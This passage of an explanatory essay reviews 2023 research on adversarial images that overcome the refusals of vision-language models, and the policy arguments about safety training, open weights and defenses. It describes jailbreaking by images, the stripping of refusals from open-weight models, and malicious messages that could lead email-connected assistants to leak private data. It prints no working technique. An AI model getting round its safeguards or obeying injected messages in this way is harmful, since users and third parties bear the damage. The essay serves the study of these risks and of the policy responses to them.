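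The original objection applies again to capable models with open weights, because a user can remove the refusals directly. An image would help an attacker most against a capable hosted model whose weights they can obtain but whose running copy they cannot change.

### What the 2023 papers said about policy

In 2023, some participants in policy debates wanted to make reinforcement learning from human feedback a standard requirement. Qi and colleagues quote a commentator, Zenner, who suggested that the European Union's AI Act could promote and standardise such methods. They reply that attackers may find such training easy to bypass in models that accept images, especially if they have the weights. They argue that safety training on text does not automatically cover other kinds of input, and that each new kind needs its own investment and defences. They ask policymakers to keep rules flexible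 enough to be updated as good practice changes.

The experiments support the claim about text, since images overcame refusals that the language models had learned from text alone. They did not test safety training that includes adversarial images, so they give no reason to think such training would be useless. The results are a good argument against a law that treats one specified training method as sufficient.

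Qi and colleagues also warn that openly releasing the weights of powerful models could be hazardous, because nobody can enforce a provider's filters on private copies, though they do not propose a ban. They are right about the hazard, but adversarial images are no longer the best evidence for it. 10a Labs' counts show that many people remove refusals from open models outright, and that deleting the original release does little once others have copied it. A regulator deciding whether a developer should release a model's weights should assume that someone will make a version without refusals, whether or not the model accepts images.

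Narayanan and colleagues accept that alignment is fragile. Because models without refusals already exist, they would strengthen defenses where people use the output, such as on social networks that have to deal with disinformation. For a plain chatbot, they compare alignment with content moderation, where a single failure usually does little damage and a company can still find and block offenders later. For assistants that can reach a user's email or documents, they instead compare it with software security, because one malicious message from a stranger could be enough to steal private data.
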